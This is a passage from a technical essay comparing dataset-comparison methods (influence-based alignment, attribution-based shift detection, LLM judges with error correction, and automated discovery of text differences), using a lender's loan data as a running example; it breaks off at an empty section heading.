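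The printed algorithm also mistakenly calculates the scores on the records used for training. When the training loss is at its minimum, the gradients of those records add up to zero, so every score would be zero unless the classifier has a penalty on its parameters. The scores should come from records held back from training, which the paper's definition of influence allows.

### Tests on census and credit records

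The first test again compared the men (D) and women (D′) in the Adult census records, using models that predict from age and education whether a person earned at least $50,000. Babbar and colleagues identified 50 influential women, who averaged 46 years of age and 13.4 years of education, compared with 36 and 9.9 for all the women in D′. Thirty-eight of the 50 earned less than $50,000. They concluded that women with less than 14.5 years of education are more likely than men to have a low income, and that a few well-educated, middle-aged women, most of them with low incomes, largely account for this association.

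The published numbers support only part of this conclusion. Among the influential women, 24% earned at least $50,000, compared with 10% of all the women and 29% of the men, who averaged only 10.1 years of education. This suggests that education raised women's incomes less than men's. But the 50 influential women can't account for the income gap between the sexes. Removing them lowers the share of high earners among the women from 10.1% to 9.4%, which slightly widens that gap. Removing them narrows only the gap between the feature importances of models trained on men and on women, so the conclusion would mislead a reader who took it as a statement about wages.

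The paper also understates how much data it removed, describing the 50 women as about 1% of D′ when its table lists 1,000 women, which makes them 5%. A caption to the chart of importances gives the number removed as 20, or 2%. The 1% figure is correct for the second test, on the HELOC credit reports, where the 50 influential examples came from a group of 4,559.

Babbar and colleagues again split these reports at an external risk score of 70. The paper's main text calls the people with scores up to 70 "low risk", but an appendix calls them "high risk". A higher score evidently means a lower risk, since 67% of this group defaulted, compared with 26% of those above 70.

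| | Score up to 70 (D) | Score above 70 (D′) | Influential examples in D′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 5,312 | 4,559 | 50 |
| Average length of credit history | 67 months | 87 months | 107 months |
| Average share of accounts never overdue | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| Defaulted | 67% | 26% | 88% |

The influential examples had better records than most people in their group and no known recent credit enquiries, yet 44 of the 50 defaulted. According to Babbar and colleagues, these examples are a large part of why credit history length, the share of accounts never overdue and the time since the last enquiry are unusually important in the group above 70.

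It is hard to see why they would have this effect. These people are exceptions to the rule that a good record goes with repayment, so removing them should make a good record a better guide and raise its importance. Instead, its importance moved towards the lower value found in the other group. An ordinary SHAP value also doesn't depend on whether the person repaid, so two people with identical credit files would get identical attributions, and the method could not pick out the one who defaulted. The paper's notation lists the correct answer as an input to the importance measure, so its version may work differently, but the paper does not explain how.

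Still, a lender would probably want to know about 44 people with nearly spotless records who defaulted. Its staff could check the files for fraud, unrecorded debts or wrong labels. Babbar and colleagues suggest that users might also remove such records, or generate others, to reduce the difference between the datasets. That would be risky for a lender because, if the defaults are genuine, deleting them would make the feature importances more alike but make the next model worse at predicting defaults by similar applicants.

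### Whether the right records were chosen

An influence score estimates how removing a record would change the dataset classifier's loss, but the aim is to align the feature importances. Babbar and colleagues tested whether the estimates are accurate and whether changing the loss helps align the importances. For the first test, they removed individual records, retrained the classifier and measured its loss. The measured changes matched the estimates on both the Adult and HELOC datasets. They warn that the match may be worse for classifiers more complex than logistic regression.

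Next, they removed growing numbers of influential records and retrained the models for the actual task. They defined alignment as the percentage by which the distance between the two datasets' importances shrinks, so a fall from 0.10 to 0.07 gives an alignment of 30%. Alignment rose with the first few removals, then usually levelled off or fell. Their explanation is that only a limited number of records push the importances apart, and that further removals take away records that were keeping them similar. They therefore advise choosing a small group with the highest scores. Records with small positive scores may have the opposite effect to the one predicted.

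The test would be more convincing with a control. Removing 50 random women, or 50 random women with a similar education, would show how much of the improvement came from the influence scores. Removing almost any group of well-educated women might have a similar effect.

To test robustness, the researchers drew five bootstrap samples from one dataset and checked whether the influential examples in the other kept their order. They used Kendall's tau, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The values were around 0.9975, so only about one pair in 800 changed order. That is impressive, but the test resampled only one of the two datasets and kept the candidates for removal fixed. A lender with a slightly different set of new applicants might have found different influential examples, and the test doesn't show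 how different.

The choice of ε also affects the result, since it determines how many models are in the Rashomon set. The average age, education and default rate of the influential examples varied with small sets and became fairly stable with sets of around a hundred models. Larger sets take longer to process, and in the Adult test the running time rose into the thousands of seconds. When computing the full set is impractical, Babbar and colleagues suggest using the best model from each bootstrap sample.

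### One model on old and new data

The largest obstacle for the lender is that this method needs correct answers for both datasets, and the lender doesn't have them for D′ yet. But the lender can immediately calculate its existing model's attributions for the new applicants.

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, define an explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of these attributions and the distribution of attributions for the original data. To detect it, they use a dataset classifier, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab do. They train the classifier to distinguish attributions for the new records from attributions for original records that the model did not train on. If its AUC is about 0.5, the features are contributing to the predictions in the same way as before. If the AUC is clearly higher, the classifier's coefficients show which features' attributions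 have changed.

In the loan example, an attribution of −12 points becomes three times as common, and the classifier reaches an AUC of 0.70, just as it would with the credit histories themselves. If credit histories instead stay the same and home ownership, which the model doesn't use, rises from 20% to 60%, a classifier trained on the raw records again reaches 0.70, but one trained on the attributions stays at 0.50. Adding home ownership to any combination of the other features leaves the prediction unchanged, so its Shapley value is zero for every applicant in both D and D′.

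Mougan and colleagues confirmed this with simulated data. They drew 50,000 records with three independent features and made the correct answer depend only on the product of the first two. Then they added 1 to the third feature in every new record. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected the shift in the inputs but no difference in the model's predictions or attributions.

Attributions can also reveal a shift that does not appear in any single feature's distribution. In another simulation, the correct answer was again the product of two features, x₁ and x₂, both averaging zero. The features were independent in the original data and had a correlation of 0.2 in the new data. Each feature kept the same distribution, and tests on the inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. When only one feature is known, the expected value of the product is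 still zero, so Shapley's formula splits the product equally and gives each feature x₁x₂/2. The correlation raises the average of x₁x₂ from 0 to 0.2, and so raises each feature's average attribution from 0 to 0.1.

Comparing predictions would also catch this shift, but it can miss others. Suppose a model adds two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2, and the two ranges then swap. The distribution of predictions stays the same, but the first feature now contributes more and the second less. A change in the distribution of predictions, however, always changes the distribution of attributions, because attributions add up to the prediction minus a constant.

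### How it compares with simpler detectors

Carlos Mougan's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), compares the method with several others. In one test, he gradually increased the correlation between two features. In another, he used US income records and gradually added people from an ethnic group that was missing from the training data. He ran this second test with both a logistic regression and boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A good detector's output should rise steadily with the size of the shift, so the table gives the correlation between that output and the size of the shift, with 1 as a perfect score.

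| Method | Correlated features | New group, logistic regression | New group, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on attributions | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Classifier on inputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Classifier on predictions | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on inputs | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Distance between predictions | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Ranking of feature importances | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

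The attributions gave consistently good results, but were never much better than the best alternative. In the first test, the distance between the old and new predictions did nearly as well, and in the second, a plain test on the inputs did slightly better. The classifier on inputs may also have scored poorly (0.18) because of the type of classifier used. If it was a logistic regression, like the one Mougan Navarro used on the attributions, it would be poor at detecting a change in correlation when the averages stay the same. A more flexible classifier could probably have detected the change.

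The last row of the table shows the results of a method from Nigenda and colleagues (2022), which checks whether the features keep the same *order* of importance. It misses any change in importance that leaves the order the same. In the opening example, the importance of credit history rises from 4.8 to 8.4 points, but its rank doesn't change if it was already the most important feature.

The better argument for attributions is that they help locate a shift. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 census data from California to predict whether people's commutes took more than 20 minutes, then applied it to data from 2018. The classifier detected the smallest change in California itself and the largest in Puerto Rico, where the attributions for citizenship status had changed most. That makes sense, because the census has a separate code for citizens born in Puerto Rico and other US territories.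 An analyst could also have noticed the change in the raw data, but only among many other differences, some of which hardly affect the model.

The result depends on the model as well as on the data. Mougan Navarro trained models to predict software developers' pay from American responses to a survey, then applied them to responses from other countries. The same change of country produced different explanation shifts in a logistic regression and in boosted trees. This is an advantage for a lender with two models, since the same new applicants may be a problem for only one of them.

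### What labels add

A pure concept shift leaves the unlabelled data unchanged, so attributions from a fixed model can't reveal it. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say their method also can't predict how far accuracy will fall.

Mougan Navarro showed that labels make it possible to detect when features change roles. He used two features, x₁ and x₂, with the same distribution in both datasets. The label was x₁²x₂ in the first dataset and x₁x₂² in the second, plus noise. Tests found no difference in the distributions of the inputs, labels or predictions. But when he trained a separate model on each dataset, the distributions of the models' attributions differed clearly.

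The method that Babbar and colleagues propose needs labels, but its best defence is that separate models can reflect a change in the relation between inputs and answers, which a fixed model cannot. With labels, the lender could also measure its model's accuracy directly, and should do that first. If accuracy has fallen, the lender can then use the importances to learn which features have become better or worse guides. A sensible order would be to check the attributions when the applications arrive and compare separately trained models once the repayments are known.

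### Attributions as an alarm

Monitoring attributions is older than the term "explanation shift". Mougan and colleagues trace the idea to Scott Lundberg and colleagues, who tracked SHAP values in 2020 to find possible bugs in a model's data pipeline.

For example, on the day the credit bureau changes its format, the lender's software misreads the files of half the applicants with long histories, and the attribution of credit history for those applicants drops from +3 to −12 points. A chart of daily averages would show that feature alone falling from 0 to −6 overnight. The date and the column name would point staff towards the file import. But a sudden rush of real applicants with short histories would produce the same chart, so staff would still have to open the files to find the cause.

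Mougan Navarro recommends checking for a shift before the predictions are released, so that they can be withheld if necessary. It is uncertain how well this would work in practice. His tests used simulations and public survey data, in which he knew that a shift had occurred and often controlled its size. In a bank or a hospital, the data change a little all the time, and with enough records the classifier will find differences that are real but trivial. The tests don't show how many alarms the staff would receive or how many would be worth their attention.

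### Features that carry the same information

When features are correlated, their attributions depend on how the analyst handles the correlation. Suppose that everyone in D with a long credit history owns a home and nobody else does, and that the model uses only credit history. The attribution of home ownership for an applicant with a short credit history then depends on the analyst's choice, even though the model doesn't use home ownership.

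One version of SHAP changes each feature independently of the others. Home ownership then has no effect on the prediction and receives 0, while credit history receives the full −12 points. Another version measures how learning a feature's value changes the expected prediction. Learning that an applicant doesn't own a home reveals that she has a short credit history, so either fact changes the expected prediction by the same amount, and each feature receives −6.

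Both answers are defensible. The first describes the model more directly, but it involves predictions for impossible applicants, such as homeowners with short histories. The second avoids these but assigns importance to a feature the model never uses. This matters for explanation shift because Mougan and colleagues used a version of the second kind for linear models. With that version, a feature's attributions are certain to be zero only if the model ignores it and it is unrelated to the features the model uses. In the simulation with the unused third feature, the features were independent, so the problem did not arise.

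If some good trees in a Rashomon set use income and others use credit history, averaging over the set gives importance to both, so the result no longer depends on which tree the software happened to find. But averaging is still a convention for dividing importance between features. In the second version of SHAP, adding a third column with the same information would change each feature's share from −6 to −4 points, even if the applicants and predictions stayed the same. The total stays at −12 however many columns share it, so it is safer to report closely related features as a group, and to be suspicious when one appears to gain importance at the expense of another.

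### What an attribution leaves open

Even without correlated features, an attribution may reveal little about what the model would do in a slightly different case. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that SHAP and similar methods can do no better than random guessing at some questions about a model's behaviour. The result holds for any method that is complete, meaning the attributions add up to the difference between the model's prediction and the average prediction, and linear, meaning the attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of their attributions. It applies to moderately rich model classes, a condition neural networks easily meet.

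Suppose one model predicts a better chance of repayment after 12 months of credit history, and another only after 60 months. If nobody in D has a history between 12 and 60 months, the two models make the same predictions throughout D. An applicant with 10 months of history gets an attribution of −12 points under both models. But four more months would raise her prediction only under the first model, so she can't use the attribution to decide whether to wait.

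The theorem is less of a problem for detecting shifts. If an analyst calculates attributions in the same way for both datasets and the attributions have different distributions, then the inputs must also differ in features that affect the attributions. This inference doesn't require guessing how the model would behave in other cases. The theorem also shows only what *can* happen, not that attributions are usually uninformative, and Babbar and colleagues use small decision trees, which are much simpler than neural networks. The theorem is more of a problem when an analyst goes further, for example by concluding from the Puerto Rican results that the model would predict different journey times if people's citizenship status changed.

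For questions like that, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question and then running the model repeatedly to answer it, which can work better than a complicated attribution method. The lender could take the 600 new applicants with short histories, add four months to each history, and count how many predictions change.

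## Comparing texts on attributes chosen in advance

Suppose the lender also asks applicants to write a few sentences about why they want a loan. Neither prototypes nor feature importances would help it much to compare the old statements with the new ones. Prototypes depend on distances, which have no clear meaning between texts. Using word counts as features avoids this problem, but a collection of texts can easily contain tens of thousands of different words, and a single word reveals little without its context. "Debt" appears in both "I have no debt" and "I can't pay my debt". Formality depends on many words at once.

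The alternative is to compare texts by attributes, meaning properties that a person can check, such as "mentions an unpaid debt". The analyst writes a short list of attributes. A language model, called the judge model, reads every text and answers yes or no for each attribute. The analyst then compares the share of yes answers in D and D′. The answers form a table with a few readable columns, so the analyst can also use methods designed for tables, such as a dataset classifier.

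### Human and ChatGPT answers

Babbar and colleagues tried this on HC3, a collection of human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions. Guo, Zhang and colleagues compiled it soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and described it in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?* (2023). Babbar and colleagues used the 58,546 human answers in the English part as D and the 26,903 ChatGPT answers as D′.

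Babbar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a close relative of the model behind ChatGPT at the time, as the judge. For each answer, they sent it a prompt with the text, five questions about attributes and an instruction to reply to each question with only yes or no. The table gives the share of yes replies. The last column covers ChatGPT answers that they later rewrote in a less formal style.

| Attribute | Human | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, rewritten |
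|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent writing structure | 59.4% | 99.2% | 69.9% |
| Formal language | 22.6% | 93.2% | 10.1% |
| Neutral tone | 77.5% | 99.6% | 68.9% |
| Subjective opinion | 26.9% | 0.9% | 17.5% |
| Technical references | 35.0% | 35.2% | 18.3% |

People and ChatGPT differ most in formal language, by 71 percentage points, and hardly at all in technical references. A logistic regression using only the five yes-or-no answers identified the writer correctly 85% of the time.

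Formality alone could account for that figure. Guessing "ChatGPT" for every formal answer and "human" for every informal one is right for 77.4% of the human answers and 93.2% of ChatGPT's, or 85.3% overall with equal numbers of each. The other four attributes may therefore have added little. The result would also be less impressive if the test set kept HC3's proportions, because guessing "human" every time would be right 69% of the time.

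Guo and colleagues had already found these differences by asking volunteers to read at least 100 sets of answers each and describe what they noticed. The volunteers said ChatGPT was more organised, formal and neutral than people, and less subjective, which covers four of the five attributes. They also thought people cited sources in more detail, but the judge found no difference in technical references. This may be due to the question's wording, since "technical references" could mean citations or just technical terms.

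Some of the gaps could come from the questions instead of the writers. Babbar and colleagues compared all the human answers with all the ChatGPT answers, without matching them by question. Questions from the online forum Reddit account for 88% of the human answers but only 62% of ChatGPT's. Even if people and ChatGPT wrote identically on every source, this imbalance could produce a gap of up to 26 points in an attribute. That is too small to explain the gaps in formality and structure, but it could in principle explain the 22-point gap in neutral tone and nearly all of the 26-point gap in subjective opinion. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the maximum requires an attribute that every Reddit answer has and no other answer has. Comparing answers to the same questions, which HC3 makes easy, would show which gaps remain without the imbalance.

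### Making the ChatGPT answers less formal

Babbar and colleagues then tried to make the datasets more alike. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to paraphrase each ChatGPT answer in more colloquial language, and had the judge assess the new versions. When they applied the same logistic regression to the human and rewritten answers, its accuracy fell from 85% to 45%. They took this as a sign that the datasets had become more similar.

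The fall in accuracy is weak evidence that the rewriting made the datasets indistinguishable, because the classifier was not retrained. It had learned that formal answers come from ChatGPT, but the rewriting made ChatGPT's answers less formal than the human ones. The old formality rule is still right for 77.4% of the human answers but for only 10.1% of the rewritten ones. The average, 43.8%, is close to the reported accuracy of 45%. Reversing all the classifier's guesses would raise its accuracy to 55%, which is better than chance on equal numbers of human and ChatGPT answers and could not happen if the datasets were indistinguishable.

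A new classifier could use the differences that remain. Technical references, which did not help distinguish the two before, now appear in 35.0% of the human answers and 18.3% of the rewritten ones. With equal numbers of each, guessing "human" when an answer contains technical references and "rewritten" otherwise would be right 58.4% of the time. A classifier trained on all five attributes could probably do better.

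The rates are better evidence that the datasets moved closer together. The gap shrank from 71 points to 13 in formality and from 26 to 9 in subjective opinion, and it also narrowed in structure and tone. But the gap in technical references grew from almost nothing to 17 points, which suggests that the rewriting removed content as well as changing the style. Someone who wanted training data that sounded more human would have to decide whether that loss was acceptable. GPT-3.5 both rewrote the answers and judged the results, so the rates reflect what GPT-3.5 classifies as informal, and people might judge the texts differently.

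A proper test would be to train a new classifier on the human and rewritten answers, preferably on the full texts, and check whether it could tell them apart better than chance.

### Counts that need no judge

A program can count some attributes exactly, such as length. Guo and colleagues found that ChatGPT's answers in HC3 averaged 198 words and the human answers 143. On medical questions the averages were 210 and 93, but for explanations of computer-science terms, the human text, which came from Wikipedia, was slightly longer on average.

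*What's In My Big Data?* (Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) applied sixteen such analyses to ten huge collections of text, most of them used to train language models. Babbar and colleagues present their own method as a formal version of this approach. The software finds duplicates by converting each document into a short code, called a hash, and looking for codes that occur more than once. About half of the documents in RedPajama and 66% of those in The Pile had an exact copy in the same collection, while C4 had no exact duplicates. Nearly 1% of the documents in The Pile were exactly 8,194 characters long, and Elazar and colleagues traced these to a set of mathematics problems cut to that length. A judge model that reads one text at a time would miss both the duplicates and the repeated length.

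Counts are less reliable when a character pattern is used to find text with a particular meaning. Elazar and colleagues used a pattern to search for email addresses and checked 100 matches from most of the collections by hand. All the checked matches in RedPajama were real addresses, but only 43% were in The Pile. The raw counts were 46 million for The Pile and 35 million for RedPajama. Correcting for false matches lowered The Pile's count to about 20 million, which put it below RedPajama. Elazar and colleagues could not estimate how many addresses the pattern had missed.

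### How judge errors distort a comparison

A judge model can make both kinds of error. Its sensitivity is the share of texts with the attribute for which it answers yes. Its specificity is the share of texts without the attribute for which it answers no. Together with the true rate, they determine the rate that the analyst observes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

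Suppose 10% of the lender's old statements and 30% of the new ones mention an unpaid debt, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. In D, the judge correctly answers yes for 9% of all statements and wrongly answers yes for another 18%, so the measured rate is 27%. In D′, the same calculation gives 27% + 14% = 41%. Both measured rates are too high, and the gap between them is 14 points instead of the true 20.

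If the judge's error rates are the same for both datasets, the observed gap is the true gap multiplied by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, or 0.7 here. The judge therefore understates differences, but it doesn't create or reverse them as long as J is above zero.

The comparison is more misleading when the judge's error rates differ between the datasets. Suppose the judge often mistakes a repaid debt for an unpaid one, and the old application form asked about repaid loans while the new one doesn't. The specificity might then be 0.8 for D and 0.95 for D′. If 10% of the statements in each dataset mention an unpaid debt, the lender would measure rates of 27% and 13.5% and conclude that applicants with unpaid debts had become half as common, although only the form had changed.

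Unequal errors can also hide a real difference. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had those error rates in the HC3 study, with a specificity of 0.8 for the human answers and 0.95 for ChatGPT's, the almost identical measured rates for technical references would correspond to true rates of 21% for the human answers and 36% for ChatGPT's. Errors of this size could not explain the 71-point gap in formality. Babbar and colleagues consider language models fairly reliable at recognising the five attributes, but report no check against human labels.

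### Correcting the rates by hand

To correct the rates, people need to label a random sample of texts from each dataset and compare their labels with the judge's answers. This gives estimates of the sensitivity and specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) then solves the equation above for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

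Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the first loan example, it turns 27% back into 0.07/0.7 = 10%, and 41% into 0.21/0.7 = 30%. In the second, the new dataset's 13.5% becomes 0.085/0.85, also 10%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the formula works only if the judge answers yes more often for texts that have the attribute than for texts that don't.

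Dividing by J also magnifies the sampling error in the estimates. Suppose the lender labels 200 statements from D by hand and the true rate is 10%. The share of yes labels in that sample has a margin of error of about 4 points. If the lender instead uses the 200 labels to correct the judge's answers, the margin is about 8 points, even if the judge has read an unlimited number of statements. In this case, the lender would get a more precise estimate from the hand labels alone.

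A newer method, PPI++, combines the two sources. It starts from the rate in the hand-labelled sample and adjusts it if the judge's answers suggest that the sample is unusual:

estimate = hand-labelled rate + λ × (judge's rate for all texts − judge's rate for the sample)

The weight λ is larger for better judges and zero for a useless one. For this judge, the best value is about 0.32. If a hand count shows that 12% of the sample mention an unpaid debt, and the judge answers yes for 29% of the sample but 27% of all statements, the estimate is 12 − 0.32 × 2 = 11.4%. The margin of error falls only slightly, from about 4.2 points to 3.7, but the judge's errors can no longer make the estimate much worse.

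### How accurate current judges are

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out how accurate a judge model must be for Rogan and Gladen's correction to be more precise than hand labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% when the true rate is 50%, and above about 93% when it is 10%. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, which collects people's votes on which of two chatbot answers is better. None was accurate enough at any true rate, although Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, came closer than weaker models. Predicting people's preferences is probably harder than recognising formal language. On AlpacaEval, another collection of chatbot answers, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

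Lee and colleagues recommend the correction partly because an analyst can reuse error rates from one dataset on another with a different true rate. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on both datasets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can go badly wrong when they differ. In that study, Mistral Large judged whether two smaller models had answered biology questions correctly. The first model's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than the second's, but the judge's J was only 0.09 on the first model's answers, compared with 0.38 on the second's.

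| Method | Estimated lead of the first model |
|---|---|
| True value | +4.8 points |
| Judge's answers without correction | −12.7 points |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points (interval from −63.5 to +52.8) |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points (interval from +5.9 to +23.7) |

The shared correction made the comparison worse, because dividing by a small J enlarged a gap that was already in the wrong direction. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but overestimated the lead. Fiedler therefore advises reporting J for each set of answers, and weakening the conclusion if J is low or differs much between them. The lender should do the same for D and D′, which requires hand-labelling a sample from each. Biology was the worse of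 the two subjects Fiedler discusses in detail, and judging whether an answer is correct takes more subject knowledge than judging its tone.

A judge can also get the overall rate nearly right while making many individual errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge model to check whether titles recommended by language models existed in a shop's or website's catalogue. The judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled out, so its overall rate was only 4 points too low. The cancellation helps when comparing rates, but all 24 errors affect a classifier that uses the answers for individual texts. On one of the catalogues, a simple word-matching rule estimated the overall rate more accurately than the judge.

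The same paper estimated specificity for a film catalogue from only three titles that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. An analyst therefore needs to hand-label enough examples both with and without the attribute, which can take a large sample if one kind is rare. The labelling form also showed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have biased the human labels towards it. It is safer to hide the verdict until the person has decided.

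### What the list leaves out

Even a perfect judge can find differences only in the attributes on the list. Guo and colleagues' volunteers noticed that ChatGPT sometimes invented facts, including legal provisions that didn't exist. This probably matters more than formality to someone deciding whether to rely on its answers, but none of the five attributes covers it. Even if one did, a judge that sees only the text might miss the problem, because an invented law can look much like a real one.

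Babbar and colleagues concede that they know of no general way to choose the attributes, especially when the analyst doesn't know what task the texts are for. A longer list would miss fewer differences, but the analyst would have more error rates to check. The analyst could also ask a language model to read some of the texts and propose attributes. The lender could sensibly start by having loan officers read a few dozen statements from each dataset, without knowing which dataset each came from, and write down what they would want to know before approving a loan.

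## Finding text attributes that nobody listed in advance

A list of attributes can contain only what its author suspects, and people can be wrong about even a well-known dataset. Researchers had long used SUBJ, a collection of sentences about films, to test whether models can tell subjective text from objective text. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) analysed SUBJ with a program that searches for differences without a list. The program described the "objective" sentences as plot summaries and the "subjective" ones as quotes from film reviews. The 2004 paper that introduced SUBJ confirms that the dataset contains 5,000 snippets from a review site and 5,000 sentences from plot summaries. Someone who believed the dataset was about subjectivity would be unlikely to list "is a plot summary".

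Loan officers who read a few dozen statements can notice things they didn't expect, but they will miss most of the rare ones. A person who reads 50 statements has a 60% chance of seeing no example of an attribute that occurs in 1% of them. Software can search far more text. One approach has a language model read samples from both datasets and describe the differences. Another uses a neural network to score every text on thousands of features, so the analyst can compare how often each feature occurs in each dataset.

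### Proposing differences and checking them

Zhong and colleagues used GPT-3, which could take in only about ten short texts at once. Their 2022 method has four steps:

1. Train a dataset classifier and use it to pick out texts that are especially typical of one dataset.
2. Show GPT-3 five texts from each dataset and ask it to complete a sentence about how they differ. Repeat this with other samples until there are 60 candidate descriptions.
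3. Give a second model, the verifier, 400 random pairs of texts, one from each dataset, and ask which text each description fits better.
4. Keep the five descriptions that identify the source of the texts most accurately.

For a yes-or-no attribute, the score in the third step equals the AUC of a dataset classifier that uses only that attribute. This AUC is 50% plus half the gap between the attribute's rates in the two datasets. If 10% of the lender's old statements and 30% of the new ones mention an unpaid debt, the score is 60%.

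The verifier is necessary because each sample has only ten texts. In about a third of samples, the five new statements would mention unpaid debts no more often than the five old ones, and every sample contains accidental differences that GPT-3 might report instead.

Zhong and colleagues tested the method on 54 pairs of text collections that people had already described. They rated the output themselves, without knowing which version of the system had produced it, and counted a success if any of the five descriptions was close to a human one. A smaller GPT-3 model succeeded on 7% of the pairs alone, 31% with the verifier, and 61% when they also trained it on examples of the task. The largest model, with both additions, succeeded on 76%, or 57% if a description had to have mostly the same meaning as the human one. The collections also differed by design, usually in one obvious respect, whereas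 the lender's old and new statements might differ slightly in many.

Such a description can lead to a test of a model. In a collection of text messages, the program reported that spam contained more hyperlinks. Zhong and colleagues tested a spam filter that had been trained on that collection and was 99% accurate on similar data. They gave it ten of their own research messages that contained links. The filter classified all ten as spam, but none of them after the links were removed.

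### Adding a goal

The following year, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, let the user say what kind of difference to look for, such as the side effects of two drugs. They named this task D5. A good answer has to be relevant to the goal and also valid, meaning that it describes a true difference. They measure the validity of a description h as

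V(h) = average of T(h, x) over dataset A − average of T(h, x) over dataset B

where T(h, x) is how certain people are, from 0 to 1, that h is true of the text x. If people are always certain, V is simply the gap in rates, or 20 points for the unpaid debts.

SYND5 is a benchmark of 300 pairs of artificial datasets for testing systems automatically. Each pair differs in two ways, only one of which is relevant to the goal. For example, all of A might be in English and all of B in French, while most of A is about sport and most of B about art. If the goal concerns topics, the answer "is in English" is true but counts as wrong.

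| Method, with GPT-4 proposing | With the goal | Without the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals checked on more texts | 27% | 15% |
| Proposals not checked | 8% | 5% |

The scores without a goal are hard to interpret, because the irrelevant difference separates the two datasets completely and the relevant one usually doesn't. Even a perfect search without a goal would nearly always report the irrelevant difference and score close to zero. The 27% is more informative, because GPT-4 was given the goal and still missed the relevant difference in almost three out of four cases. That result is from 2023, and current models would probably do better.

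On 675 real problems, a version of the system using GPT-3 produced 3,296 discoveries. Human checks are expensive, so Zhong and colleagues picked 21 that were relevant and seemed likely to be true, and paid crowdworkers about $1,500 to judge them on texts the system hadn't seen. Thirteen were confirmed after a correction for multiple tests. The other eight may have been false, or the samples of fewer than 200 texts may have been too small to confirm them.

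The size of the differences was also uncertain. According to the model that checked the proposals, reviews of Air Canada's low-price wing mentioned a lack of legroom 38 percentage points more often than reviews of Air Canada itself, but the crowdworkers' answers gave a gap of only 16 points. Over the five discoveries that the paper describes in detail, the gaps averaged 25 points for the model and 11 for the crowdworkers. The model's samples were too large for chance to explain this discrepancy. The model may have made different errors on the two datasets, or the crowdworkers' hesitant answers may have made real gaps look smaller.

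*Explaining Datasets in Words* (2024) extended the approach from finding single differences to fitting statistical models whose parameters are attributes in plain language, such as "asks about COVID symptoms". These attributes can define clusters of texts, classify texts or describe how texts change over time. The lender could use such a model to follow its statements from month to month instead of comparing only two batches.

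GPT-3 and the early verifiers are now obsolete, but newer systems still separate proposing differences from checking them. The larger change is that many now use statistics on the whole dataset to find features that distinguish the texts, and use a language model only to name those features.

### Coding texts with a sparse autoencoder

As a language model reads a text, it represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of several thousand numbers, x. Single numbers in this list rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that converts x into a much longer list, a, in which nearly every number is zero, and then tries to rebuild x from it:

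a = σ(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

The network learns the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vectors b₁ and b₂. The function σ usually replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|aᵢ|, where the first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises activity in a. The network therefore learns to represent each token with few active features. In practice, many features each come to stand for a single concept, such as dogs, that nobody chose in advance. A language model then labels each feature by comparing passages where the feature is active with passages where it isn't.

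Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, turned this into a method called HypotheSAEs. They train an autoencoder on embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole text. They then select the features that best predict some outcome and have a language model label only those. The outcome could be clicks on a headline or which dataset a text came from. In tests on real data, they found about twice as many statistically significant relationships as earlier methods, using a tenth to a hundredth as much computing as recent methods based on language models.

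*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general toolkit, first released in December 2025. It uses a ready-made autoencoder with 65,536 features, trained on the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. Llama only processes the texts, so any person or model could have written them. A feature counts as present in a text if it is active on at least one token. The software subtracts each feature's frequency in one dataset from its frequency in the other and keeps up to 200 features with the largest differences. A language model relabels these features and condenses them into at most ten descriptions. A judge model then checks whether each description fits each text.

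If the lender's new statements mentioned unpaid debts much more often, a feature for unpaid debts would appear near the top of the list, even if nobody at the company had thought to look for debts.

### What the toolkit found

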